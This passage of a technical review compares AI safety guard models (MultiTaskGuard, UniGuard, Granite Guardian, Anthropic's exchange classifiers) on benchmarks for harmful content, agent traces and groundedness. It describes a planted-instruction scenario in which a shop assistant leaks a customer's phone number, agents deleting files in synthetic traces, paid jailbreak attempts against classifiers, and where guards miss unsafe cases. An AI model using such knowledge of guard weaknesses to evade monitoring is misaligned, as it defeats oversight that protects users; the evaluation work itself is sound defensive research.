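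MultiTaskGuard wins on six of the seven sets, including both injection sets, and loses on BeaverTails by 1.6 points. On the company's own tests, it wins on general safety, financial advice and tax advice but loses by a point on injection.

MultiTaskGuard's average lead of 8.5 points over TaskGuard is evidence against serious interference between tasks, but the two also differ in how much training they received. Before any tuning, MultiTaskGuard was trained on a million synthetic samples covering 251,000 policies, each with a description of the policy in the input. TaskGuard skipped this stage and was tuned on at most 5,000 samples for its one policy. Some of the lead could come from the extra guardrail text. The team did not give the single-task classifiers comparable extra training, so the results can't separate its effect from that of combining tasks.

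MultiTaskGuard is also not fully unified. O'Neill and colleagues found that it worked best when they tuned only its final layer for each task. This supports sharing nearly all of the weights and keeping a small separate part for each risk, a compromise usually missing from the debate between unified and specialist models.

The team went on to merge specialists with the shared model. In the simplest method, the merged weights are a weighted average of the weights θ of several trained models:

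$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_j w_j\, \theta_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

A search tried up to 50 combinations and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data. The resulting guard is called UniGuard but is unrelated to Pham and colleagues' model of the same name. It raised the average only from 90.48 to 90.76. The search ran separately for each policy, so an operator would apparently end up with a different merged guard for each.

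Specialising a guard by field rather than by type of harm can also create a trade-off between specialist and general performance. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard for finance, medicine and law. When its developers used a stronger language model to write the training responses, F1 on their specialist test rose from 92.7 to 94.5, but they returned to the weaker model to keep a better balance with performance on general benchmarks.

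*Fence* (2026) reports that small guards trained for one application beat a large language model given only a general prompt. Only the small guards were trained on data from the application, so the result supports training on such data more than it supports using separate models.

### Fourteen guards on eight kinds of harm

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 open guards on 79,331 samples. All three work at Domyn, and unlike most comparisons, theirs includes no guard from their own company. They ranked the guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than a false alarm. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from their published precision and recall.

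| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 74% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 69% | 25% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 25% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 16% | 10% |

Qwen3Guard ranks first on recall but flags nearly half of the safe samples. If recall and the share of safe text passed count equally, it drops to seventh. The team ran it in strict mode; in loose mode, its recall would drop to 47% and it would rank tenth. The ranking therefore reflects how strict each guard's settings are as much as how well it tells safe text from unsafe.

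Harsh and colleagues found almost no relation between a guard's size and its recall across 14 guards (a correlation of 0.21, which could easily be due to chance). Size may still matter, because the guards come from different developers with different data, and within the Qwen3Guard family the larger models did better on GuardZoo.

The guards differ more by category. On average they caught 78% of the text about suicide and self-harm but 43% of the threats. EthicalEye, one of the smallest, had the best recall on harassment (90%) and profanity (92%) but caught only 19% of the violent text. MD-Judge, a general guard with 7 billion parameters, caught 99% of the violent text but 43% of the profanity. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard, found a similar spread under Instagram's rules, with an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for impersonation.

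EthicalEye's results support specialised guards, but a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee good performance. MetaHateBERT, which only detects hate speech, caught 20% of it, the lowest share of all 14. A few small classifiers are too little evidence for the team's conclusion that general guards outperform specialised ones. Comparisons can also test specialised guards on tasks they weren't built for. Minko and colleagues ran PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI's injection detector on general content safety, where they averaged F1 scores of 35.7 and 32.5. Those scores don't measure how well the two detect attacks.

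The labels in the 14-guard comparison raise a further doubt. All of the safe samples and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings with continuations. An automatic toxicity scorer rated both parts, and Harsh and colleagues labeled a sample unsafe if the average of the two scores exceeded 0.5 for any type of toxicity. A harmless opening that scores 0.1 is therefore labeled unsafe if its continuation scores 0.95. They write that they tested only prompts. If the guards received only the openings, some of the harm they missed was not in the text they were given.

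This may help to explain why gpt-oss-safeguard has an F1 of only 38 here. On other test collections, Minko and colleagues measured an average of 83.3 and Calvi and colleagues 84.9. The gap of 45 points between tests of the same guard is about a hundred times RouteGuard's lead over the best single model. The score of a guard that reads a written policy also depends on how the tester words that policy.

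## From single messages to conversations and agent traces

Most of the scores so far come from tests on single prompts or replies, but a guard may have to detect the same harm in other forms. Suppose the shop's assistant is about to give one customer's phone number to another.

| Form | What the guard receives |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A message asking for the phone number of whoever complained about these headphones |
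| Conversation | Several turns in which a customer asks whether anyone else had this fault, how the shop fixed it and how to reach that person, and a last reply with the number in it |
| Agent trace | A customer's request for help with a return, the assistant's search, the ticket it found, and a call to an email tool with the number in the message |

The harm is explicit in the prompt, but in the agent trace the customer has done nothing wrong and the phone number appears in a single tool call argument. A written policy adds another difficulty because it can make the same action right or wrong. For example, the shop might let its assistant send phone numbers to couriers but not to other customers.

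Guards built for prompts and replies do badly on agent traces. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 1,000 synthetic traces of agents using tools, 497 of them unsafe. The traces average nine turns and nearly 4,000 tokens, and in some, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8% of the unsafe traces and Llama Guard 4 caught 30.9%.

One solution is to check each form separately, as MAS-Guard does with a prompt for each kind of event. UniGuard instead trains a single small model to handle all the forms.

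### How UniGuard learns from several forms

Pham and colleagues started with the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They took 1,000 examples, some clear and some difficult, from four public datasets of prompts and replies. A language model then wrote conversations, single-agent traces and multi-agent traces around each example. This gave 8,482 training examples, about 70% of them agent traces.

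UniGuard reads a case and computes a hidden state *h* for every token. It then combines these into one summary of the whole case:

$$\bar{h}_i = \sum_t a_{it}\, h_{it}, \qquad a_{it} = \frac{e^{\,w^{\top} h_{it}}}{\sum_r e^{\,w^{\top} h_{ir}}}$$

The learned vector *w* determines how much each token counts, so a phone number in one tool call can outweigh pages of harmless log entries. A classifier turns the weighted summary of the tokens into probabilities *p* for "safe" and "unsafe".

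Three losses, or measures of error, guide the training. The classification loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct label *y* of each case in a batch *B*:

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \log p_i(y_i)$$

A case adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1.

This loss treats a prompt and a trace as unrelated examples even if they came from the same case. The contrastive loss links them. It compares shortened versions *z* of the summaries and pulls together two forms of one case that have the same label. For a form *i* and its partner *p*, the loss is

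$$L_{\text{ctr}}(i,p) = -\log \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_p / \tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_a / \tau}}$$

where the sum covers the partner and the other cases in the batch, and τ is 0.07. Suppose a trace has a similarity of 0.5 to its partner and 0.6 to one unrelated case. The fraction is then 0.19 and the loss 1.64. If training raises the similarity to the partner to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.3, the loss falls almost to zero.

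The calibration loss compares the model's confidence *c* in its verdict on one form with a reliability score *r*. This score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on the other forms of the same case with the same label, a set called *P(i)*:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} p_j(y_i)$$

$$L_{\text{cal}}(i) = 0.2\,\max(0,\; c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\; r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2$$

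The loss is zero when the gap between the model's confidence and its reliability score is 5 points or less. Beyond that, it penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, because confident mistakes never reach a human reviewer. If the model is 95% confident about the trace but its reliability score is 60%, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.3², or 0.018. If the two percentages are swapped, the penalty is 0.009.

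With the published settings, each batch holds only two forms of a case, so the "average" normally comes from a single partner. The calibration loss also may not penalize a confident mistake. If the model wrongly labels the trace safe with 95% confidence but labels its partner correctly with the same confidence, the two confidence scores match, so there is no calibration penalty and only the classification loss corrects the error.

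The full training objective adds the three together:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + 0.3\, L_{\text{ctr}} + L_{\text{cal}}$$

The method assumes that all forms of a case contain the same harm, as in the phone number example. In the example that Pham and colleagues publish, the harm differs between forms. The original is a harmless reply about how to give a good presentation at work. In the generated agent trace, the user asks an agent to delete old presentation files and it deletes all of them. In the multi-agent trace, confidential figures end up in a slide deck after a failed privacy check. In the conversation, the assistant advises a company founder to hide a product's bias from investors.

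All three generated examples are unsafe and mention presentations, but the harms have little in common. The contrastive loss pulls them together anyway, so UniGuard may partly learn to recognise topics. Recognising the topic would also be enough to do well in a test on held-out training data, where the example closest to a given one came from the same case 43% of the time, up from 3% for the original Qwen3Guard.

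### Steady scores across three benchmarks

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on ATBench and on two benchmarks that supply a written policy with each case. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, PolicyGuardBench, which pairs records of a web agent's steps with rules it might have broken. The second, DynaBench, comes from the developers of DynaGuard, a guard that judges text against user-defined policies. The last row shows what a guard would score if it flagged everything, calculated from the published shares of unsafe cases.

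| Guard (F1) | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.30 | 59.53 | 13.19 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 60.47 | 59.25 | 75.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.89 | 62.96 | 75.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.52 | 81.79 | 76.90 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
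| Flagging everything | 66.4 | about 59.5 | unknown |

Each specialist guard beats UniGuard on the benchmark it is most closely tied to. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a guard for agent traces and shares several authors with ATBench. PolicyGuard-4B, trained on PolicyGuardBench's training data, leads UniGuard by 23 points on that benchmark but misses nearly all the unsafe traces in ATBench. UniGuard never scores below 64 and is the most consistent of the open guards, although it is also among the smallest.

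But UniGuard's ATBench score is the same as that of a guard that flags every trace. Such a guard would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.7%, the share of traces that are unsafe:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.497 \times 1}{0.497 + 1} \approx 0.664$$

On ATBench, a guard that flags every trace and one that flags none are each right about half the time, but their F1 scores are 66.4 and 0. The smaller guard from Pham and colleagues matches the score for flagging everything, and their versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters are close to it, at 67.05 and 66.82. The 57-point rise over Qwen3Guard could therefore come mostly from flagging many more traces. The match may also be a coincidence, since a guard with precision and recall of 66.4% would get the same F1, but Pham and colleagues don't publish precision or recall.

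On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard beats a baseline that flags everything by about 5 points, so it seems to have learned something about following a policy. Llama Guard 3 almost exactly matches that baseline. Wen and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 was right only 42.5% of the time, about the same as flagging everything. A safety guard has little to detect when an agent breaks a rule without doing anything dangerous, as when it buys two cakes but the policy allows one.

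AgentDoG's lead on ATBench also looks weaker given its false alarms. Li and colleagues report a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 59.2%, so it flagged about 60% of the safe traces. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 in their test, 76.7, and flagged about 40% of them. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 74.9 but flagged only 18%, so an operator who wants agents to finish their work might prefer it.

In Pham and colleagues' results, UniGuard comes within 0.12 points of GPT-5.2 on ATBench but trails it by 17 points on PolicyGuardBench and by 6 on average. Li and colleagues, however, measured GPT-5.2 at 71.8 on ATBench, 5 points higher than Pham and colleagues did.

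General models' scores on PolicyGuardBench also depend heavily on who ran the test. Pham and colleagues report an F1 of 63.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Wen and colleagues reported 86.8 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. Different prompts or test samples seem a likelier cause than a decline in the model. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 12B scored 87.7 without training on the benchmark, about the same as PolicyGuard-4B. PolicyGuard-4B's clearer advantage was speed, as it took 22.5 milliseconds per case and Gemma took 51.3.

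PolicyGuardBench can't reliably distinguish between the best guards. A language model assigned most of the benchmark's labels, and people agreed with 89.8% of the 287 they rechecked. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy is 90.1%, so some of its errors may be errors in the labels.

UniGuard's training data classifies agent failures by risk source, failure mode and real-world harm, the same three dimensions that ATBench uses. The published training trace includes one of ATBench's labels, "choosing_malicious_tool". So although Pham and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as unseen forms, ATBench tests whether UniGuard can handle a new trace format more than whether it can recognise new kinds of failure.

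### What the extra losses and forms contribute

Pham and colleagues removed the contrastive and calibration losses separately and together. The calibration errors below are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Training | ATBench F1 | PolicyGuardBench F1 | DynaBench F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 | 43.4 |
| Classification loss only | 46.67 | 55.02 | 65.50 | 32.8 |
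| Classification and calibration | 42.58 | 37.61 | 64.42 | 8.4 |
| Classification and contrastive | 65.99 | 66.82 | 74.77 | 30.0 |
| All three losses | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training on the new examples accounts for about 71% of the average gain in F1, and the contrastive loss accounts for the rest. The calibration loss adds nothing to F1 on average, but it brings the model's confidence much closer to its actual accuracy. Temperature scaling, an established alternative that divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number after training, left an average calibration error of 18.5.

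A guard can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. On a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, a guard that guesses and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Operators need confidence scores that separate likely mistakes from reliable verdicts, so Pham and colleagues also let UniGuard decide only the cases above a confidence threshold. They tuned the threshold on their own data, aiming to leave at most 20% of cases to reviewers.

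UniGuard then decided 73% of the ATBench cases, with an F1 of 75.0. It decided 78% of the PolicyGuardBench cases, but sending the rest to people raised F1 there only from 64.8 to 67.2. Without the calibration loss, the model decided only 34% of the ATBench cases but had an F1 of 87.5 on them. Pham and colleagues prefer the calibrated version because it leaves less work for reviewers. They don't compare the two versions at the same share of automatic decisions, so it is unclear which one is better at selecting the cases to decide.

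UniGuard also reports what happens when one form of data at a time is removed from training. Leaving out single-agent traces lowered F1 by about 4 points on both ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, though it also removed nearly half of the training examples. Leaving out conversations changed no score by more than 0.4 points. The paper gives the number of generated conversations as 1,000 in one place and 2,000 in another, and it reports no separate test on conversations. It therefore provides better evidence about agent traces than about long conversations.

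Training on the new forms barely reduced UniGuard's performance on ordinary messages. Across eight tests on prompts and replies, its F1 averaged 0.35 points lower than the original Qwen3Guard's, and the largest drop was about one point. Six of these tests come from datasets that also supplied training examples, but the scores barely changed on the other two either. This is evidence against the task interference that Mo and colleagues found between agent safety and other risks, although their guards also had to name the category.

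### What a verdict on a finished trace leaves out

The shop can't tell from an "unsafe" label whether a ticket contained a planted instruction or the assistant leaked a phone number by itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a rival guard, argues that a bare verdict is not enough in production. Its model also returns a risk category and a confidence score, so an operator can block clear cyber-abuse automatically and send doubtful financial advice to a person.

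Finding the cause is much harder than noticing that something went wrong. AgentDoG correctly identified the source of the risk in 46.8% of ATBench's unsafe traces, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33.6%. They correctly identified the type of failure in only 16.5% and 13.5%, respectively. Part of the difficulty comes from the categories, since human annotators agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time.

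A verdict on a finished trace also comes too late to stop an action such as a refund. Wen and colleagues tested PolicyGuard-4B on the first few steps of an agent's work, and its accuracy was 91.0% after one step and 81.9% after five. They suggest that an agent's first action often indicates what it will do later. But Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model that missed most violations in full traces, scored 90.9% after one step. A guard that rarely flags anything can apparently score well that early, so PolicyGuard-4B's high accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict violations.

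In a simulation where PolicyGuard-4B could stop an agent's actions, the share of tasks that the agent completed within the rules rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. The agent still failed or broke a rule in most tasks.

Synthetic traces are another limitation. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may simplify how real agents use tools and memory. Still, when Li and colleagues trained a general model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 synthetic traces, its F1 on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 82.0 to 87.3. But R-Judge's records are much shorter than ATBench's, and success on short real traces does not guarantee success on long ones. AgentDoG's accuracy is 91.8% on R-Judge and only 64.0% on ATBench.

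Developers can make training examples more realistic by running the tools. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) executes each tool call and records the outcome before deciding whether the call broke a policy. Every violation in the data uses a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a guard has to check the arguments and the context. People reviewed the test cases, which come from 254 scenarios kept out of training. Compared with putting the policy in the agent's own prompt, the best set-up with a trained guard reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer harmless requests. Shang and colleagues work at AWS, which sells guardrails.

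Developers of specialist guards still adapt their tests to each new kind of agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps its broad risk categories fixed but customises the detailed categories and the trace format for agents such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. UniGuard is meant to avoid the work of adapting to each new setting. However, Pham and colleagues do not claim that it can handle new tools or new kinds of harm, so it is unclear whether it would do as well without that work.

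They also did not test whether UniGuard can detect answers that the retrieved documents don't support, and the model cannot steer a conversation as a dialog rail does.

### Judging a prompt and its response together

Many systems check the user's message with one classifier and the model's reply with another, so the second classifier may have to judge a reply that means little by itself. "Yes, you can use both at once" is fine if the customer asked about two discount codes, but dangerous if he asked about two cleaning products that give off toxic gas when mixed.

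Anthropic first used separate classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches as Claude writes it, each time together with the prompt. The existing input classifier could do this without special training. A guard trained on prompts can therefore transfer well when the change is as small as adding the reply.

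The team paid people to try to bypass several versions. The table gives each version's compute relative to the separate classifiers. A bypass method counts as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Relative compute | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
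| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe on Claude's internal states, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Joint judgement halved both the rate of serious failures and the refusals, but it used 50% more compute because a larger model checked the replies. The comparison therefore changes both the classifier's size and its input, so the larger model may explain part of the improvement.

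The failure rates also rest on very few events. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally hard to defeat, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. Joint judgement makes sense as an idea, but this test alone doesn't establish that it is more robust.

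Later versions of Anthropic's classifier system need less compute. In the final version, a simple classifier reads the internal states Claude already computes, much as PGuard does with the models it protects. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier, and the system combines both scores for the final decision. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the company's first published system. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%.

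Most of that drop in refusals came before the final version. The separate classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues used as their baseline already refused only 0.073% of requests, and the final version refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic took all these measurements on its own product.

The exchange classifier is unified in that it covers both input and output, but specialised in that its written rules concern only a few kinds of weapons. The shop could similarly combine the two approaches with a personal-data detector that reads the customer's question and account details along with each reply.

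## Retrieved documents and grounded answers

Assistants that search a company's files before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), often raise problems that a guard can't solve from the text of an exchange alone. "Retrieval safety" can refer to any of four questions, and each requires different information to answer.

| Question | What a check needs |
|---|---|
| Is the document relevant? | The user's question and the document |
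| Does the document support the answer? | The document and the answer |
| Does the document contain planted instructions? | The document and, in subtle cases, the user's request |
| May this user see the document? | The user's identity and the document's access rules |

A document can pass one of these tests and fail another. The support ticket in the shop example is relevant, since it concerns the same headphones, but it contains a planted instruction and another customer's phone number. If the assistant repeats that number, a groundedness check should pass the reply, because the number is in the ticket. Groundedness means agreement with the documents, whether or not they are true, so the check should also pass a wrong answer taken from an outdated returns policy.

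A text classifier can't determine whether a user is allowed to see a retrieved document. Suppose a manager and a new employee ask a company's assistant the same question about planned redundancies. The search finds the same memo and the model drafts the same answer, but only the manager is allowed to read the memo. A classifier that receives only the question, the memo and the answer returns the same result for both users, so it must be wrong for one of them. More training can't help, because the classifier's input doesn't include who is asking.

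Ordinary software can determine exactly whether a user may read a memo by checking the user's identity against the memo's access list, so no classifier is needed. The check should run during the search, with the user's own rights, so that a memo the user may not read never enters the prompt. Detectors can still help when the access rules are wrong. If someone has saved a list of card numbers in a folder open to all staff, a personal-data detector may catch it even though the access check lets it through.

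### One template for many risks

The other three questions depend on text, so one guard model could in principle answer them all. The clearest attempt is Granite Guardian, a family of IBM models that check for harm, jailbreaks, relevance and groundedness. Later versions also check for faulty tool calls. IBM trained the first two models, which have 2 and 8 billion parameters, from its Granite 3.0 language models.

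In *Granite Guardian*, the 2024 paper on these first models, every request to the guard follows the same template. The opening line instructs the model to act as a safety agent and specifies which message to judge. The relevant texts come next, between markers, followed by a definition of one risk. The request ends with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No".

An operator can switch to another risk by changing the definition and the texts, without retraining the model. The profanity definition excludes slurs against particular groups, so an operator who turns on only that check may let them through. The groundedness definition covers invented details, misreadings and conclusions that go beyond the documents. In the paper's example, a passage states that a film was first shown on July 16, 1964, by a man born on December 24, 1922. The answer gives the man's birth date as the screening date.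 That date appears in the passage, so a search for matching words would not find the mistake.

The texts supplied to the guard depend on the risk:

| Check | Message to judge | Other text supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in a prompt | User's message | None |
| Harm in a reply | Assistant's reply | User's message |
| Jailbreak | User's message | None |
| Context relevance | Documents | User's message |
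| Groundedness | Assistant's reply | Documents |
| Answer relevance | Assistant's reply | User's message |

The groundedness check does not receive the user's question. If a customer asks whether she can return her headphones after five weeks and the assistant replies "Yes, you can", the guard's input doesn't show what "yes" refers to. An operator would need to have the assistant answer in self-contained sentences, or add the question to the guard's input and test whether the guard still works.

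None of the checks looks for instructions planted in documents. The jailbreak check receives only the user's message, so the planted line in the shop's ticket never reaches it.

Granite Guardian is a single model, but it needs a separate call for each check, so running all six on one exchange takes six calls. Separate verdicts on profanity or violence take more. GLiNER Guard, by contrast, scores a text for several labels at once. An operator who uses Granite Guardian has only one model to deploy and update, but saves less computation than one might expect from a "unified" model.

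### Training data and the yes-or-no score

IBM used human labels mainly for harm detection. In the first round, annotators judged 7,000 pairs of prompts and replies, with three annotators per pair. The prompts came from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to make its models less harmful. IBM then had people label 1,000 more pairs that an early version of the guard had scored near the boundary between harmful and harmless, along with about 2,000 synthetic pairs.

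IBM used a language model to write the bad examples for the retrieval checks. It started from public datasets of questions, passages and correct answers, and asked the model for three kinds of fault. One passage describes Peggy Seeger as an American folk singer who has lived in Britain for more than 30 years and was married to James Henry Miller. The question asks for the nationality of Miller's wife. The answer "British" is ungrounded because the passage contradicts it. The answer "She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years" is true but doesn't answer the question, so it illustrates poor answer relevance. If the question instead asks for the name of Seeger's father, the passage is irrelevant because it doesn't mention him.

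For groundedness, IBM added two older datasets that label whether one sentence follows from another. Both sources give the guard many clear mistakes, but a language model asked to write a wrong answer may make different errors from an assistant trying to answer correctly.

To get a probability, the software takes the 20 most likely first tokens of the guard's answer. It adds up the probabilities *P* of those that contain "yes" (the set *U*) and those that contain "no" (the set *S*), ignoring capital letters:

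$$p_{\text{risk}} = \frac{\sum_{u \in U} P(u)}{\sum_{u \in U} P(u) + \sum_{s \in S} P(s)}$$

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.42 and "no" 0.01. If the guard counts only the capitalised words, the risk is 0.40 / 0.82, or 49%, and a threshold of 50% lets the text through. If it counts all four, the risk is 0.55 / 0.98, or 56%, and the guard flags the text. OpenGuardrails compares the scores of only two words, so it can't add in variants like these.

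### The 2024 tests

IBM tested the first models only on harm and groundedness, saying that benchmarks for the other risks had not yet settled. The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a guard gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Granite Guardian's 8B model had an AUC of 0.871 on a pool of harmful and harmless prompts and replies, and the best rival, Llama Guard 2, had 0.841. But AUC covers all thresholds, including many that an operator would never use. At a 1% false positive rate, Granite Guardian detected 29% of the harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 detected 32%. Granite Guardian also detected every jailbreak prompt in the ToxicChat set when IBM gave it the jailbreak definition, but recall doesn't measure how many harmless prompts it would flag.

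For groundedness, IBM compared its models with three that other developers had trained for that task alone.

| Model | Parameters | Trained for | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 7B | Groundedness | 0.873 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 8B | Many risks | 0.854 |
| WeCheck | 0.4B | Groundedness | 0.850 |
| ANLI-T5 | 11B | Groundedness | 0.815 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 2B | Many risks | 0.800 |

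The larger Granite Guardian came second and had the best score on three of the nine datasets, so training on many risks did not stop it from checking groundedness well. But WeCheck almost matched it with a twentieth of the parameters. An operator who needs only a groundedness check would gain little accuracy from the larger model.

The comparison is also less about retrieval than IBM's heading, "RAG hallucination risk benchmarks", suggests. Five of the datasets contain summaries of news articles, three contain dialogue, and one contains sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. Granite Guardian trailed WeCheck most on a set of very short news summaries, scoring 0.719 to WeCheck's 0.830.

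### Version 4.1

IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026. Its model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, compares it with earlier versions. The scores below are for the guard answering without writing out its reasoning. The groundedness and tool-call scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a guard's accuracy on good cases and on bad cases.

| Version | Parameters | Harm (F1) | Groundedness | Tool calls |
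|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 8B | 79 | 70.9 | 64 |
| 3.2 | 5B | 78 | 66.5 | 61 |
| 3.3 | 8B | 81 | 76.1 | 74 |
| 4.1 | 8B | 79 | 76.0 | 79 |

Between versions 3.3 and 4.1, detection of faulty tool calls improved by 5 points, groundedness stayed the same and harm detection fell by 2 points. The fall could be a sign of task interference, but it varied by benchmark, with F1 falling from 84 to 79 on BeaverTails and rising from 77 to 83 on OpenAI's moderation set. IBM had also switched to a newer base model, which could explain changes in either direction. From 3.1 to 4.1, harm detection showed no net change, while groundedness improved by 5 points and detection of faulty tool calls by 15. This is mild evidence that one model can handle more checks without getting worse at its earlier ones.

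Size matters more for some checks than for others. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* says researchers removed redundant layers from an 8B model to make a 5B one that runs 1.4 times as fast "without any loss in accuracy". In the model card's tables, the 5B version is a point behind version 3.1 on harm but more than 4 points behind on groundedness. An operator who chose the smaller model for its harm scores could get a noticeably worse groundedness check.

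The tool-call check compares a proposed call with the user's request and the list of available tools. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The assistant labels the video's number "video_id", but the tool's parameter is named "aweme_id", so the guard flags the call. The check's definition also covers calls that don't fit the user's request, so it could apply to a refund the customer never asked for. Most of the faults it lists are technical, though, such as invented tools or invalid values.

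Version 4.1 improves most on rules that operators write themselves. On a test of whether replies follow several instructions at once, balanced accuracy rose from 45.8% to 84.4%. The underlying language model scored 56.9% when given the same rules in a prompt but without the guard training.

With IBM's built-in definitions, "yes" means that the reply is harmful or ungrounded, but with a written rule such as "The response contains no more than 3 sentences", it means that the reply follows the rule. If an operator's software blocks on every "yes", it will block the replies that follow such a rule and pass those that break it. Version 3.3 may have mixed up the two meanings internally. With reasoning turned on, it scored between 36% and 40% on three tests of such rules, well below the 50% that guessing would give, which is hard to explain unless it reversed many answers.

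Reasoning adds little to version 4.1's scores. It raises groundedness from 76.0 to 76.4 and lowers the harm and tool-call scores by a point each. It does give operators an explanation to read alongside the verdict. In the film example, IBM's documentation shows version 3.3 picking out the relevant sentence and identifying the wrong date as the error. According to the model card, however, the reasoning may not reflect how the guard reached its verdict.

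The 4.1 tables contain no scores for context relevance or answer relevance, two of the three retrieval checks. IBM trained and tested the guard only in English, and recommends it for monitoring and spot checks where moderate cost and delay are acceptable. Although IBM supplies the most unified guard, it expects some operators to use specialist parts. It points to a separate model with 38 million parameters for faster checks on hate and profanity, and offers add-on weights, called adapters, for more specific tasks.

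### Unified and dedicated groundedness checks

The groundedness scores for versions 3.1 to 4.1 come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets. Each case has one or more documents, a claim, and an expert's label for whether the documents support the claim. As LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains, the public ranking tests every system without adjusting its threshold to each dataset. *HalluGuard* (2025), which presents a small model for checking RAG answers, gives the formula for balanced accuracy:

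$$BAcc = \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP} \right)$$

*TP* and *TN* are the positive and negative cases that the checker classifies correctly, and *FN* and *FP* are the positive and negative cases it gets wrong. Accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases count equally, so a checker that labels every claim as supported scores 50%, even if most claims are supported.

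Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports 77.4% for the 7B MiniCheck model, the dedicated checker that came first in IBM's 2024 test. Granite Guardian 4.1 scores about a point lower than this specialized model of similar size. The two models were trained on different data, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by combining tasks, but the loss is probably not large.

Bespoke Labs also claims first place on the leaderboard, which no longer fits the published scores. HalluGuard's results table lists Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model, at 77.6%. *GauntletScore* (2026), whose title claims only to match the best published checkers, reports 79.5%. The averages hide large differences between types of text:

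| System | Average | RAGTruth | CNN summaries | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 85.9 | 69.1 | 60.2 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 59.8 | 60.3 |

Granite Guardian trails GauntletScore by 3.5 points, or by 2.2 if the summaries of CNN news articles are excluded. GauntletScore's advantage over either of its two "readers" working alone is greatest on the longest documents, and it peaks at 9 to 11 points on the CNN summaries. The choice between the systems might therefore matter more to a law firm with long contracts than to a shop with a one-page returns policy.

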